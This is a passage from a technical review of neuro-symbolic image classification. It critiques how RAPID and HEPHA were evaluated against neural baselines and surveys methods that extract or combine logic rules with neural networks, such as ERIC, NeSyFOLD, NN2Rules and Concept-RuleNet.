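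| Neither, just more random labelled images | 83.6 (14) | 55.6 (28) | 80.0 (29) | 67.9 (30) |

Without the edits, accuracy on birds falls by 19 points, and RAPID drops below ResNet-18. With the edits but no corrections, all four scores match the full system's exactly. That version starts with three labelled images and learns nearly everything else from the handwritten rules. Both versions seem to end up close to those rules, in which case the 86.1% mostly reflects how well a few researchers with access to birding websites can describe three warblers. Testing the handwritten rules alone would have taken minutes and settled this.

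Only the glaucoma result survives without any editing, though RAPID then needs 21 rounds instead of 4.

Rules have a real advantage here, because an expert can write down "yellow breast" and the program will use it at once, while a fine-tuned ResNet has no direct way to take in that knowledge. But the main table compares networks trained on labels with rules that had both labels and an expert's edits, so it is weak evidence of how well FOIL itself learns.

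Wang and colleagues tested FOIL more directly by training other methods on the same extracted attributes. A *random forest* trains many decision trees on random portions of the data and combines their votes. A *support vector machine* (SVM) looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes.

| Learner | Glaucoma | Birds | Occupations | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOIL, with rule edits | 85.3 | 86.1 | 88.3 | 83.3 |
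| FOIL, without rule edits | 85.3 | 66.7 | 81.7 | 73.8 |
| Random forest | 79.2 | 70.4 | 79.4 | 79.8 |
| XGBoost | 79.2 | 58.3 | 78.3 | 74.6 |
| SVM | 50.8 | 70.4 | 41.1 | 33.3 |
| Neural network | 41.5 | 42.6 | 33.6 | 34.5 |

The paper compares the top row with the rest and concludes that FOIL outperforms the alternatives on every task. The second row is a fairer comparison, because the rules in the top row were edited and the forest was not. In that row, FOIL leads by six points on eyes and two on occupations but trails by four on birds and six on traffic, which is roughly a draw with test sets this small. The forest may also have had less information, because its input seems to have been counts of each object type in the image, without colours or overlaps.

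The neural network's scores in RAPID's table are implausibly low. It did worse than a coin toss on the eyes, and about as well as guessing among three classes on occupations and traffic. These near-chance scores most likely come from a training run that failed, perhaps because of a bad setting. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built the network that RAPID uses to extract bird attributes, and put a single linear layer on top of its 112 outputs. This is about the simplest neural classifier there is, yet it picked the right species out of 200 for 76% of the test photographs, so a network can learn plenty from the attributes. The SVM's score on traffic is exactly a third, which is what it would get by giving every photograph the same label.

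### What the extractors had already learned

RAPID's claim to learn from 39 birds or 12 eyes leaves out the images that trained its extractors. The networks had pre-training too, but on different images:

| Task | The networks' training | The extractor's training |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | ImageNet, then 90 labelled birds | ImageNet, then about 6,000 CUB photographs of all 200 species |
| Eyes | ImageNet, then 60 labelled eyes | 400 eye photographs with the disc and cup outlined, plus 260 unlabelled ones |

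RAPID's bird extractor is an Inception-v3 network that Koh and colleagues fine-tuned on CUB. One of the classifiers compared with RAPID in the main table is also an Inception-v3, fine-tuned on 90 birds, and it scored 58%. The extractor was fine-tuned on more than sixty times as many labelled birds.

Those 6,000 photographs included the three species in RAPID's test. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) gives CUB's official split as 5,994 training and 5,794 test photographs, or about 30 training photographs of each species. If Wang and colleagues ignored that split and divided their birds at random, about half of their 36 test birds would have been in the extractor's training set.

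The extractor's training labels were also close to being species labels. Online workers had described the birds in CUB, one worker per photograph, and they often disagreed about details such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues resolved these disagreements by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", they gave that label to all of them. All photographs of a species therefore have the same 112 labels, and a network that learns to predict them has more or less learned to recognise the species.

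RAPID may not have used the extractor in this way, because Wang and colleagues mention eight wing colours for Kentucky warblers. That variety would be odd from a network trained on one fixed description per species, but it is what one would expect from the workers' original descriptions. If RAPID used those descriptions instead, it had human descriptions of every test bird, while the networks received only the photographs.

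The eye extractor, BEAL, raises a similar problem. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Boundary and Entropy-driven Adversarial Learning for Fundus Image Segmentation* (a different Wang from RAPID's), trained it on 400 photographs from the REFUGE collection, in which specialists had outlined the disc and the cup. They then adapted it to two other collections, RIM-ONE-r3 and Drishti-GS, by training it to draw outlines on their unlabelled photographs that resembled its outlines on REFUGE. On RIM-ONE-r3, this and a change to the network raised the overlap between the predicted and true cup from 0.74 to 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. RAPID's 305 eyes come from REFUGE, RIM-ONE and Drishti-GS, so the extractor had already adjusted to the cameras and lighting of the test images, and perhaps to the test images themselves.

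On birds and eyes, RAPID's pre-training was closer to the task, and RAPID won. On cooks and highways, ImageNet was close enough, and the networks won. This accounts for all four results at least as well as the difference between rules and weights does. (The networks weren't complete strangers to birds either. As *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) notes, ImageNet has some bird categories that may overlap with CUB's.)

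For a clinic that wants to sort eye photographs this may not matter, since BEAL is free to download and twelve labels take little work. Koh and colleagues give better evidence that named intermediate measurements can reduce the number of labels needed. They graded arthritis in knee x-rays by first predicting ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowed joints, and then predicting the grade from those. With about a quarter of the data, this did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. It didn't help with birds, where the ordinary network did better than the equivalent two-step model at every amount of data. Specialists already use cup-to-disc ratio to diagnose glaucoma, as they use bone spurs for arthritis, which may be why glaucoma is the task where RAPID needs the least help.

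### HEPHA with real users

Zhou and colleagues used 16 people instead of the script. Nine came from computer or data science, four from education, two from statistics and one from psychology. None had labelled images before, and none was an expert on birds or eyes. After 15 minutes of training, each person spent up to 20 minutes on each of three collections, out of four in total. Two collections were specialised. One had 400 photographs of four similar warblers, and the other had as many images of normal and diseased eyes as RAPID had. The other two were general, with 300 photographs of cooks, farmers and teachers in one and 300 of conference rooms, kitchens and bedrooms in the other.

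The participants used three tools: HEPHA, HEPHA with the rule editor switched off, and the ResNet18 tool, which had no rules to edit.

| | Birds and eyes | Occupations and rooms |
|---|---|---|
| HEPHA's accuracy | over 87% | over 91% |
| Lead over HEPHA without editing | 9 points | about 10 points |
| Lead over ResNet18 | 42 points | 40 points |
| Time compared with HEPHA without editing | 5 to 6 minutes longer | about the same |
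| Time compared with ResNet18 | 3 to 7 minutes shorter | 5 to 6 minutes shorter |

On the specialised tasks, people labelled 13% fewer images with HEPHA than with ResNet18. They labelled 11% fewer bird images but 6% more eye images with HEPHA than with the version without editing.

Most participants edited the rules after the first round. When accuracy stopped rising, they locked the clauses they liked and labelled more images so that FOIL could add new ones. One participant found clauses that were too broad by looking through all the images that HEPHA had given a particular label, correcting the wrong labels and learning the rule again. Another found the rules intuitive to edit, especially with the lock and ban features.

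Fourteen of the 16 participants called HEPHA the most helpful of the three tools, 12 found the learned rules easy to understand, and half strongly agreed that it saved time. Participants also reported less effort with HEPHA than with the version without editing (p = 0.042). Zhou and colleagues found no significant differences in mental demand, hurry or frustration, and they conclude that editing rules adds no burden. Sixteen people are too few to support that conclusion, because a study of that size could easily miss a moderate extra burden.

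HEPHA's 40-point lead over ResNet-18 is much less meaningful than it looks. Subtracting the gaps from HEPHA's scores gives ResNet-18 about 45% on the specialised tasks and 51% on the general ones. But RAPID's paper reports 88% for a fine-tuned ResNet-18 on what look like the same 300 photographs of cooks, farmers and teachers, after training on 90 of them. Something was wrong with the version in HEPHA's study. Starting from random weights instead of ImageNet weights, or training too briefly between rounds, could explain a score around 50%.

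The stopping rule is a simpler explanation for the time difference. Participants could stop early once they passed 60% accuracy, and otherwise had to continue for the full 20 minutes. With ResNet18, most people probably never passed 60%, so they had to stay until the end.

The 48 sessions also come to only four people for each combination of tool and collection, if each person used one tool per collection, as the description suggests. After every round, HEPHA displays its accuracy on a small set of held-out images, and participants edited the rules to raise it. Zhou and colleagues don't make clear whether they computed the final accuracy on the same images. If they did, participants had tuned their rules to the test images. Someone also had to label the held-out images, ten per class in their example, and those labels don't seem to count towards the number of images that people labelled.

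The comparison between the two versions of HEPHA is the study's most trustworthy result, because both use the same extractor, learner and method of choosing images. Editing added nine or ten points, though the editors knew little about warblers beyond what the study's tutorial had told them. In RAPID's experiments, the script's edits added 19 points on birds, 10 on traffic, 7 on occupations and none on eyes. Both studies therefore suggest that human editing accounts for much of the rules' accuracy.

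### Pre-trained features in 2025 and 2026

Today, someone building a classifier from 90 photographs would start with a much larger network than ResNet-18, trained on far more images, and would usually leave its weights unchanged. The program runs each photograph through the network and trains only a single linear layer on the list of numbers that comes out (the *features*).

*DINOv3* (2025) reports 92.4% on CUB for this method, choosing among all 200 species, with a network of about 7 billion weights. Two other large networks in the same table got 90.3% and 91.5%. With CUB's official split, the linear layer learns from about 30 photographs per species, the same number RAPID's rivals had. Those rivals got at most 74% with only three species to choose from, and RAPID got 86% with an expert's edits. An average over 200 species hides hard cases, and warblers are among the harder birds to tell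 apart. Even so, RAPID's lead over neural classifiers on birds seems very unlikely to hold up against these newer networks.

The DINOv3 result still uses about 6,000 labelled photographs in total. In *Unlocking Few-Shot Capabilities in LVLMs via Prompt Conditioning and Head Selection*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) used training sets closer in size to RAPID's. They built 1,000 small tasks from ten image collections. Each task had ten classes and four labelled images per class, or 40 images in all. Their network was Qwen2-VL, a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text together and answers in text. It has 784 *attention heads*, components that each combine information from different parts of the input. They trained a separate linear classifier on the output of each head. About a quarter of the heads classified better than the model's final internal summary of the image,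 and the best few beat it by more than ten points.

Their method ranks the heads by how well they separate the labelled images, then averages the predictions of the best ones. They report the best results so far on 12 collections, without training the network itself. The question typed alongside the image also affects the result. For example, asking "What type of bird is this?" makes the features better at separating birds. So a network can now get some help from words too, though this question is much less specific than a description such as "a yellow breast and a yellow crown".

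Without any labelled images, vision-language models did less well. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on more than a million questions and found that they still lagged behind specialised classifiers. The models did worse on finer categories, and they were better at perceiving what an object looks like than at working out its exact category from its appearance. Stronger models have come out since this version of the benchmark appeared in June 2026, so its findings probably understate what is possible now.

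For glaucoma, *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) compared pre-trained networks on a task with three classes. SwinV2-tiny, a small general-purpose network, was 93.2% accurate. RETFound, which has 303 million weights and was pre-trained on retinal photographs, was 92.6% accurate, and DINOv2-small, with 23 million weights, was 87.4% accurate. The images and classes differ from RAPID's, so the difference between 85% and 93% does not measure the networks' lead. But these networks can clearly learn to recognise glaucoma, so the scores of 51% to 74% in RAPID's table look more like a result of using old networks and 60 training images.

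Newer extractors would help rules too. RAPID's results date from 2023 and use extractors from 2018 to 2020. FOIL could now work from the output of a much better detector, so comparing modern networks with rules learned from a 2020 extractor's output would be just as lopsided as the original comparison.

### Attributes that give away the species

The current classifiers most like RAPID are *concept bottleneck models*, which Koh and colleagues made popular. A network first predicts named attributes, then a second part predicts the class from those attributes alone. On CUB, Koh and colleagues got 76% accuracy this way, compared with 82.5% from an ordinary network. Training both parts together narrowed the gap to about two points, but the attribute scores may then stop measuring the attributes they are named after.

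More recent versions have closed the gap. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026), an ordinary network scored 81.7% on CUB's 200 species, and a concept embedding model, which stores a list of numbers for each attribute instead of a single score, got 81.8%. Models that predict the species through logic rules did far worse. DCR got 19.8% and CMR about 0.5%. Guessing among 200 species would also get 0.5%, so CMR's training probably failed, as the neural network's probably did in RAPID's table.

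In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the attributes that online workers had recorded for each photograph. The best one identified the species correctly only 37.5% of the time, while concept bottleneck models that predict the same attributes from the image reached 72.6% and 76.9%. The workers made mistakes, and a graded score can hold more information than a yes or no, so 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling. But a gap of more than 35 points suggests that the predicted attributes also carry information other than the attributes themselves.

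Saralajew and colleagues traced most of the species information in the attribute scores to cues about the species as a whole. In one experiment, they limited the network so that each attribute score could depend only on an image patch 33 pixels across. The accuracy of predicting species from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. With 9-pixel patches it fell to 16%, though patches this small also kept the network from detecting many of the attributes.

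They also checked which parts of the photograph the patch model relied on. When trained on the majority-vote labels, it mostly used the head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail. Every photograph of a species has the same labels, and the head is a good clue to the species, so it is also a good clue to the attributes of other parts. Training on the workers' original descriptions greatly reduced this reliance on the head.

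In another test, they blurred the part of the bird that an attribute describes. A concept embedding model's score for that attribute fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area. The model's species prediction changed in 19% of cases.

This matters for RAPID because its bird extractor learned from the same majority-vote labels. When a rule uses "yellow breast", the predicate may mean "looks like one of the species that usually have yellow breasts", so it could be true of a bird photographed from behind. The rule may still be accurate, but an ornithologist who checks it by looking at the breast would be checking something the program never used. This is a further problem beyond the mislabelled whiteboards, because here the predicate can have the right name and pass an ordinary accuracy test. Blurring the relevant part of the image and seeing whether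 the predicate changes is an easy way to test for it.

### What a fair test needs

Both methods should learn from the same labelled images, and the test images should be new to every part of both systems, including the network that extracts attributes. For birds, that means training this network on 197 species and comparing the methods on the other three. Any loss of accuracy would show how much the network had relied on training images of the test species.

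The classifiers also need the same pre-training. The easiest way to ensure this is to put FOIL, a random forest and a linear layer on top of the same extractor, which Wang and colleagues nearly did. A second linear layer, on the extractor's internal features, would help measure how much accuracy is lost by translating those features into named attributes. The comparison should also include a modern general-purpose network, because that is what a user would otherwise choose.

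Human help is harder to equalise, because rules and networks can use different kinds of help. A time limit, like HEPHA's 20 minutes, seems the right approach. In that time, some people could edit rules while others label more images or write descriptions of the classes for a vision-language model, as in the tests in *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025). The comparison should also include handwritten rules with no learning, because FOIL is unnecessary if it can't improve on what its user would have written anyway.

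The test sets also have to be larger. Reliably telling 86% accuracy from 74% takes about 170 test images per method, or somewhat fewer if both methods label the same images, and RAPID's test set had 36 birds. Three species of CUB have only about 180 photographs between them, so researchers should repeat the experiment with, say, twenty different sets of three species and report the spread as well as the average. For the 305 eye images, five splits would let each image be tested once. In every split, researchers should decide when to stop training or editing using a separate set of images, so that they don't pick the best round by its test score.

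Finally, every table of results should include the score for always giving the most common answer. This baseline takes no training and would have changed how readers saw both studies. In HEPHA's eye task, a participant who labelled every eye "normal" would have scored 62%, above the 60% needed to leave.

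## Joining rules to a neural network

In RAPID and HEPHA, a neural network finds the objects and FOIL learns the rule. In other systems, a rule can replace the last layers of a network, imitate a network so that people can read what it does, or correct a network's doubtful answers. A program can also learn the predicates and the rule in a single training run.

### Replacing the last layers

Many image classifiers are *convolutional* networks. They slide small sets of weights, called *filters*, across the image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers that are high where its pattern occurs. Early filters tend to respond to edges and colours, and the last ones may respond to whole objects. A few more layers then combine these grids to predict a class.

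Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, replaced those final layers with rules. Their program works on a network that is already trained:

1. It runs the training images through the network and adds up the size of each filter's response to each image.
2. It takes each filter's average total as a threshold. A filter counts as true for an image if its total is above the threshold, and false otherwise.
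3. It grows a decision tree that predicts the network's answers from these true and false values. Each path through the tree becomes a clause.
4. It merges clauses that differ only in one opposite literal.
5. A person looks at the ten images that activate each filter most and gives the filter a name.

ERIC was tested on VGG16, a standard network with 512 filters in its last filter layer. The task was to tell apart three kinds of road scene chosen from five, which gives ten possible sets of three.

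| Scenes | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Clauses | Literals in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| desert, forest, street | 94.7% | 90.3% | 25 | 127 |
| desert, forest, highway | 81.5% | 81.4% | 36 | 196 |
| driveway, forest, street | 90.9% | 69.6% | 33 | 181 |
| average of all ten sets | 87.9% | 78.3% | 33 | 178 |

The rules lose almost ten points of accuracy on average, with losses ranging from zero to 21 points. Some loss is unavoidable, because the network passes on how strongly each filter responded, while a clause receives only true or false. Deeper trees recovered some of the accuracy but made the rules longer. When Townsend and colleagues extracted rules from several layers at once, accuracy fell and the number of literals grew exponentially.

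When names replace the filter numbers, one clause classifies a scene as a street if it contains a crowd and no grass. Another classifies a scene as a desert road if it contains grass and none of three kinds of tree. Townsend and colleagues concede that nobody would reason this way, but the network had been trained only on streets, forests and deserts. The desert clause mislabelled a forest road with few trees, and the network made the same mistake. The filters were hard to name. One responded to images with something in the middle, such as cars, a lake or planks of wood, and the researchers settled on the name "TreesMisc".

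*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) builds on this method. It learns the rules with FOLD-SE-M, a multi-class relative of FOLD-SE, so the clauses can have exceptions. The rules replace every layer after the last filters and classify the image. A clause might begin with the predicate 52(X), meaning that filter 52 is active in image X. The program then renames the predicate, for example to bathtub(X), so nobody has to inspect the images by hand.

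To choose the name, it compares the areas where the filter responds with regions that already have labels. A usual measure of overlap is the area that two regions share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Suppose filter 52 responds over 1,000 pixels, and these are the invented counts for two kinds of region:

| Label | Pixels with this label | Shared with filter 52 | Covered by either | Overlap |
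|---|---|---|---|---|
| bathtub | 1,300 | 700 | 1,600 | 0.44 |
| wall | 5,000 | 200 | 5,800 | 0.03 |

The program names the filter "bathtub" even if the filter actually responds to shiny white surfaces, because the program can choose only from the labels in its collection. It assigns the names after learning the rules, so a wrong name doesn't affect accuracy and accuracy tests can't reveal it.

With 512 filters, the rules can still get long. Padalkar and colleagues therefore trained networks with Elite BackProp, a method that makes each class depend on only a few filters. This made the rule set significantly smaller without reducing accuracy or *fidelity*, the share of cases on which the rules and the network give the same answer. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) shortens rules by grouping filters that respond in similar places and treating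 each group as one predicate.

Many newer image classifiers are *vision transformers*, which cut the image into patches and use attention to combine information across them. They have no filters to turn into predicates, and their units are even more likely than those of convolutional networks to mix unrelated concepts. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, add a layer whose units should each stand for one visual concept. Training keeps most of these units off for each image, the program rounds the rest to true or false, and FOLD-SE-M learns clauses from the result. They report about 5% better accuracy than the standard transformer. However, the extra layer was also trained, so the improvement doesn't show that clauses classify better than the layers they replaced.

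### Imitating a whole model

A separate rule can also describe the network's behaviour without changing the network. The main test is then fidelity, which measures how often the rule agrees with the network rather than how often it is right. A rule with perfect fidelity to a network that is 85% accurate is also 85% accurate, and it makes the same mistakes. If the rule and the network differ in accuracy, they must disagree on at least that share of cases. For driveways, forests and streets, ERIC was 21.3 points less accurate than the network, so its fidelity there was at most 78.7%.

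The simplest way to build an imitation is to replace the true labels with the network's answers and train a rule learner on those. *Decompositional* methods instead work out what each unit does from its weights. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, illustrate their decompositional method with a tiny network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. A tomato is red or yellow, and small, medium or big. Each of the two hidden units adds a score for the colour to a score for the size, subtracts 5, and outputs zero if the result is negative:

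| Unit | Red | Yellow | Small | Medium | Big |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The network predicts "ripe" if the outputs of the two units add up to at least 1. For a red, medium tomato, the units output 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 and 3 + 3 − 5 = 1, so the network predicts "ripe". For a red, small tomato or any yellow tomato, both units output 0. The network is therefore equivalent to a rule with two clauses, "red and medium" and "red and big".

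NN2Rules does this for larger networks without trying every combination. The output is a weighted sum of the inputs within any region where the same units stay active, so the program divides the possible inputs into such regions and combines them layer by layer. NN2Rules needs columns with a fixed set of values, so Lal and Mithal sorted the values in each numerical column into three ranges.

The networks had six units in the first hidden layer and three in the second. For the Adult census data, the input has 41 possible column values, so the network has 277 weights and biases. Describing it exactly took 12,802 clauses, while listing every distinct high earner in the training data would have taken only 1,793.

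Lal and Mithal also made a short version, which keeps only the clauses that cover at least one training case:

| Data | Clauses, full version | Clauses, short version | Short version's fidelity | Fidelity on the network's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception survey | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admissions | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
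| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

For nursery admissions, the short version reproduces only about half of the network's mistakes, which are the cases that someone debugging the network most wants to understand. If the test set was a fifth of the table, the short version matched 17 of the 32 mistakes. These mistakes barely affect the overall figure of 98.5%, because the network was wrong on just 1.2% of the test cases. A reader who saw only that figure would probably overestimate how much the short version explains. Networks often go wrong on combinations missing from the training data, and the short version omits the clauses for those combinations.

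High fidelity is also easy to reach when the network gives the same answer in most cases. If a network rejects 95% of loan applications, the rule "reject everyone" has a fidelity of 95% but does not explain how the network decides which applications to reject.

Even perfect agreement on the test cases doesn't show that the rule uses the same evidence as the network. Suppose a network recognises kitchens by their tiles, and the tiled rooms in the test set are the same rooms that have cabinets. A rule that looks for cabinets would have a fidelity of 100%, but a person who trusted it would wrongly expect the network to miss a tiled kitchen without cabinets.

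*White-box Induction From SVM Models* (Shakerin and Gupta, 2020) introduced SHAP-FOIL, which imitates a support vector machine and uses it to guide FOIL's search. FOIL scores literals on fewer examples as a clause grows, so it can easily choose one that fits by chance. A support vector machine is fitted to all the training cases at once. Its boundary depends on a small number of them, the *support vectors*, and it classifies a new case by its similarity to these.

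SHAP-FOIL matches each training case to its most similar support vector and picks the support vector with the most matches. It then uses SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it, to explain why the support vector machine classified that vector as positive. It adds features to the clause in order of their contribution until the clause is accurate enough. For a numerical feature, the literal is the range from the smallest to the largest value among the matched cases. As in FOIL, it then removes the cases that the clause covers and repeats the process.

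On the heart disease data this produced six clauses, while Aleph produced 15. One of the six predicts heart disease if the patient has a particular result on a thallium test, has type 4 chest pain (which means no pain) and is aged 35 to 52. A 53-year-old with the same results doesn't match the clause, presumably because the oldest matched patient happened to be 52. Five of the six clauses require type 4, so a reader could ask why having no chest pain is so strongly associated with heart disease in these data.

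Shakerin and Gupta measure fidelity with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted positives that are real with the share of real positives that the program finds. However, their scores seem to compare the rules with the true labels rather than with the machine's answers. On the heart data, the machine was 80% accurate and the clauses 90%. If both were tested on the same patients, they disagreed on between 10% and 30% of them. The clauses may well be the better classifier, but this disagreement makes them a worse description of the machine. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) also point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that SHAP can mislead when features are correlated, and that classifiers of similar accuracy can give very different rankings of the same features.

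### Running rules beside a black box

Another option is to keep both models and use the rules when the classifier has low confidence. A 2025 hybrid does this with FOLD-R++ and conventional classifiers such as support vector machines and tree ensembles. If a classifier gives a patient a 53% chance of having a disease, and a clause that is nearly always right covers the patient, the hybrid can follow the clause. At 97%, it would keep the classifier's answer. The hybrid improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount in tests on five medical datasets.

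The rules also supply explanations. The clause is the reason for the label given to the patient at 53%. For the patient at 97%, the classifier reached its answer some other way and the clause only matches it, so the clause is a weaker explanation.

Concept-RuleNet applies the idea to images, and no person has to write the predicates. Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-RuleNet*, give each part of the work to a different model:

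1. A vision-language model looks at a sample of labelled training images and lists what it sees in each class.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, turns the lists into predicates and combines up to three of them into a clause. It then rates how plausible the clause is, and the system drops clauses that score 0.7 or less.
3. For a new image, a vision-language model answers yes or no to each predicate, and the probability of "yes" becomes its score.

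A clause's score is the lowest score among its predicates, and a class gets the score of its best clause. The system then averages this with the probability that an ordinary vision-language model gives the class. In one example, that model gave a white blood cell a 48% chance of being a basophil and a 52% chance of being an eosinophil. The best basophil clause scored 0.95, so with equal weights the basophil's total was (0.48 + 0.95) ÷ 2 = 0.715. For the eosinophil to win, its best clause would have needed a score above 0.91.

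Earlier systems generated predicates from the class names alone. One produced "presence of allergic response" for basophils, which describes their function but isn't visible in a picture of a cell, and "high demand for housing" for dense housing in satellite images. Concept-RuleNet uses images to help prevent this, and its predicates appeared more often in both training and test images.

These are the accuracies with LLaVA-1.6, one of the models in the comparison:

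| Images | Model alone | With rules from class names | With Concept-RuleNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 10.1% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| Skin conditions | 36.7% | 38.2% | 48.7% |
| Land use, UC Merced | 38.7% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Land use, WHU | 27.3% | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Species | 61.3% | 61.3% | 63.5% |

The rules usually help, but the medical scores are far too low to be useful. About 19.5% of the cells in the full blood cell collection are neutrophils, so always answering "neutrophil" would match the best score in that row. About 67% of the full skin collection consists of ordinary moles, so unless the test sample had a different mix, always answering "mole" would do at least as well as the highest skin score, 66.3% with a medical model checking the predicates. The test sets also look small. The UC Merced scores match whole numbers out of 75 images, so the last step in that row, from 49.3%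 to 50.7%, is a difference of one image. Current vision-language models would probably do much better, with or without the rules.

### Training predicates and rules together

RAPID, NeSyFOLD and Concept-RuleNet learn their rules after another network has been trained for perception. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) presents γILP, which trains part of the perception and the rules at the same time. It starts with image labels but no object labels or predicates.

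γILP uses a pre-trained network to turn each object in an image into a list of numbers. It sorts similar objects into clusters and assigns each cluster to a variable. It then feeds the combinations of clusters in an image into a small network whose weights represent possible literals, and trains this network and the clusters together to predict the image's label. Literals whose weights exceed a threshold become part of a clause. To name the predicates, γILP shows a multimodal language model the objects from the relevant clusters and asks what they have in common or how they are related.

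Gao and colleagues tested it on Kandinsky patterns, simple pictures of circles, squares and triangles in red, blue and yellow. Each pattern had 30 training and 30 test images. The table gives the best accuracy from ten runs:

| Pattern | ResNet | Vision transformer | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | γILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one red object | 50% | 80% | 100% | 38% | 100% |
| At least one triangle | 50% | 90% | 100% | 78% | 100% |
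| Two pairs | 50% | 63% | 46% | 67% | 75% |

In "two pairs", the objects in each pair have the same shape, but only one pair also matches in colour. The best of ten runs is a generous measure. The 75% figure also can't come from a single run on the test set as described, because 75% of 30 images is 22.5. The results also depend heavily on the pre-trained network. With a different one, γILP got 77% on the two easy patterns and 64% on the hard one.

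For the red pattern, the first clause covered red squares and the second covered red circles and triangles, and the system merged them into "contains a red object". For the two-pairs pattern, it learned only that two objects have the same shape and different colours. This rule covers every positive image but ignores the other pair. It is also very weak. With only three shapes, any picture of four objects contains two of the same shape, so the rule rejects a picture only if all objects of the same shape also have the same colour.

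The system can also learn relations between pictures of handwritten digits, such as which number comes before another. It learned complete rules for odd, even and "less than", which need at most three variables. It ran out of time on multiples of three, which need four variables, and multiples of five, which need six. GPT-5 found complete rules for all of these relations.

Other systems train a network that already has the form of a rule. *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* (Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo, 2023) describes networks whose layers correspond to clauses joined by OR, as in FOIL's rules. These networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones, while FastLAS, a logical rule learner, could not handle 200 classes.

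Training needs literals that can be partly true, and rounding them to true or false afterwards may change the answers. Many systems calculate AND by multiplying. Two literals at 0.6 then give 0.36, which rounds to false, although both literals round to true. *Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) uses the smaller value for AND and the larger for OR. Two literals at 0.6 then give 0.6, and rounding before or after the calculation always gives the same result. The readable rules therefore classify every case exactly as the trained model did. Users can also fix the parts of a rule they already know and let the program choose the rest.

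### Explaining a model or replacing it

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) argued that a model that imitates a black box should not be used to explain decisions about bail, credit or medical treatment. If the imitation always agreed with the original model, the original would be unnecessary. If it agrees 90% of the time, it gives one person in ten a false account of the decision.

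Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Journalists approximated it with a model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replied that the approximation could not establish this, because a score that uses age and criminal history could produce a similar pattern. Nobody outside the company could settle the matter by reading the formula. Yet on data from Florida, a rule with three clauses was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts a new arrest within two years if the defendant is

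- a man aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

People can argue about whether this rule is fair by looking at the rule itself. Rudin says that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is largely a myth, and that readable models are usually as accurate as complex ones on data with meaningful columns.

The results in *NN2Rules* mostly support that. An ordinary decision tree came within about four points of the network on all four tables, and within 1.1 points on the census data. But small gaps can matter. On nursery admissions the tree scored 97.5% and the network 98.8%, so the tree made about twice as many mistakes. Even a readable type of model can be too large to read when it is accurate, like the decision tree with over 1,100 nodes that beat every rule learner on the EEG recordings.

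Townsend and colleagues object that building readability into a model restricts what it can learn, which may make it harder to discover anything new. Their network separated streets into scenes with bare walls, cars and crowds, though it had no labels for these. Also, a hospital that has bought a classifier, or a regulator who has to inspect one, can't replace it with a rule, and an imitation may be the only way to find out what it does. They need to know how well the imitation matches the classifier on the cases that matter, such as the classifier's errors.

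Photographs are the hardest case for Rudin's position, because a pixel has no meaning that could be written into a clause. Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing its parts with stored examples and explain the result as "this looks like that". A person can look at both pictures, but a network still calculates how similar they are.

### What decides "has a yellow crown"

Replacing the last layers of a neural network with rules makes only the last step readable, because a network that people can't read still computes the predicates in the rules. Such a network determines whether a bird "has a yellow crown" in RAPID, whether "bathtub" applies in NeSyFOLD, and whether each predicate holds in Concept-RuleNet.

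Mistakes in the predicates add up, too. If each predicate were right for 95% of birds and the errors were independent, all three predicates in a three-literal clause would be right for 86% of birds. All 29 in RAPID's rule for the orange-crowned warbler would be right for only 23%, though many of those mistakes wouldn't change the label.

Random mistakes lower accuracy, but information that a predicate carries beyond its name, like the species cues that Saralajew and colleagues found in bird attributes, can raise it. Researchers call this problem *concept leakage*. Suppose the score for "yellow crown" is about 0.9 for one species and about 0.8 for another. Both scores mean "yes", but a later layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. Gao and colleagues use "label leakage" differently, to mean telling the learner what the objects are.

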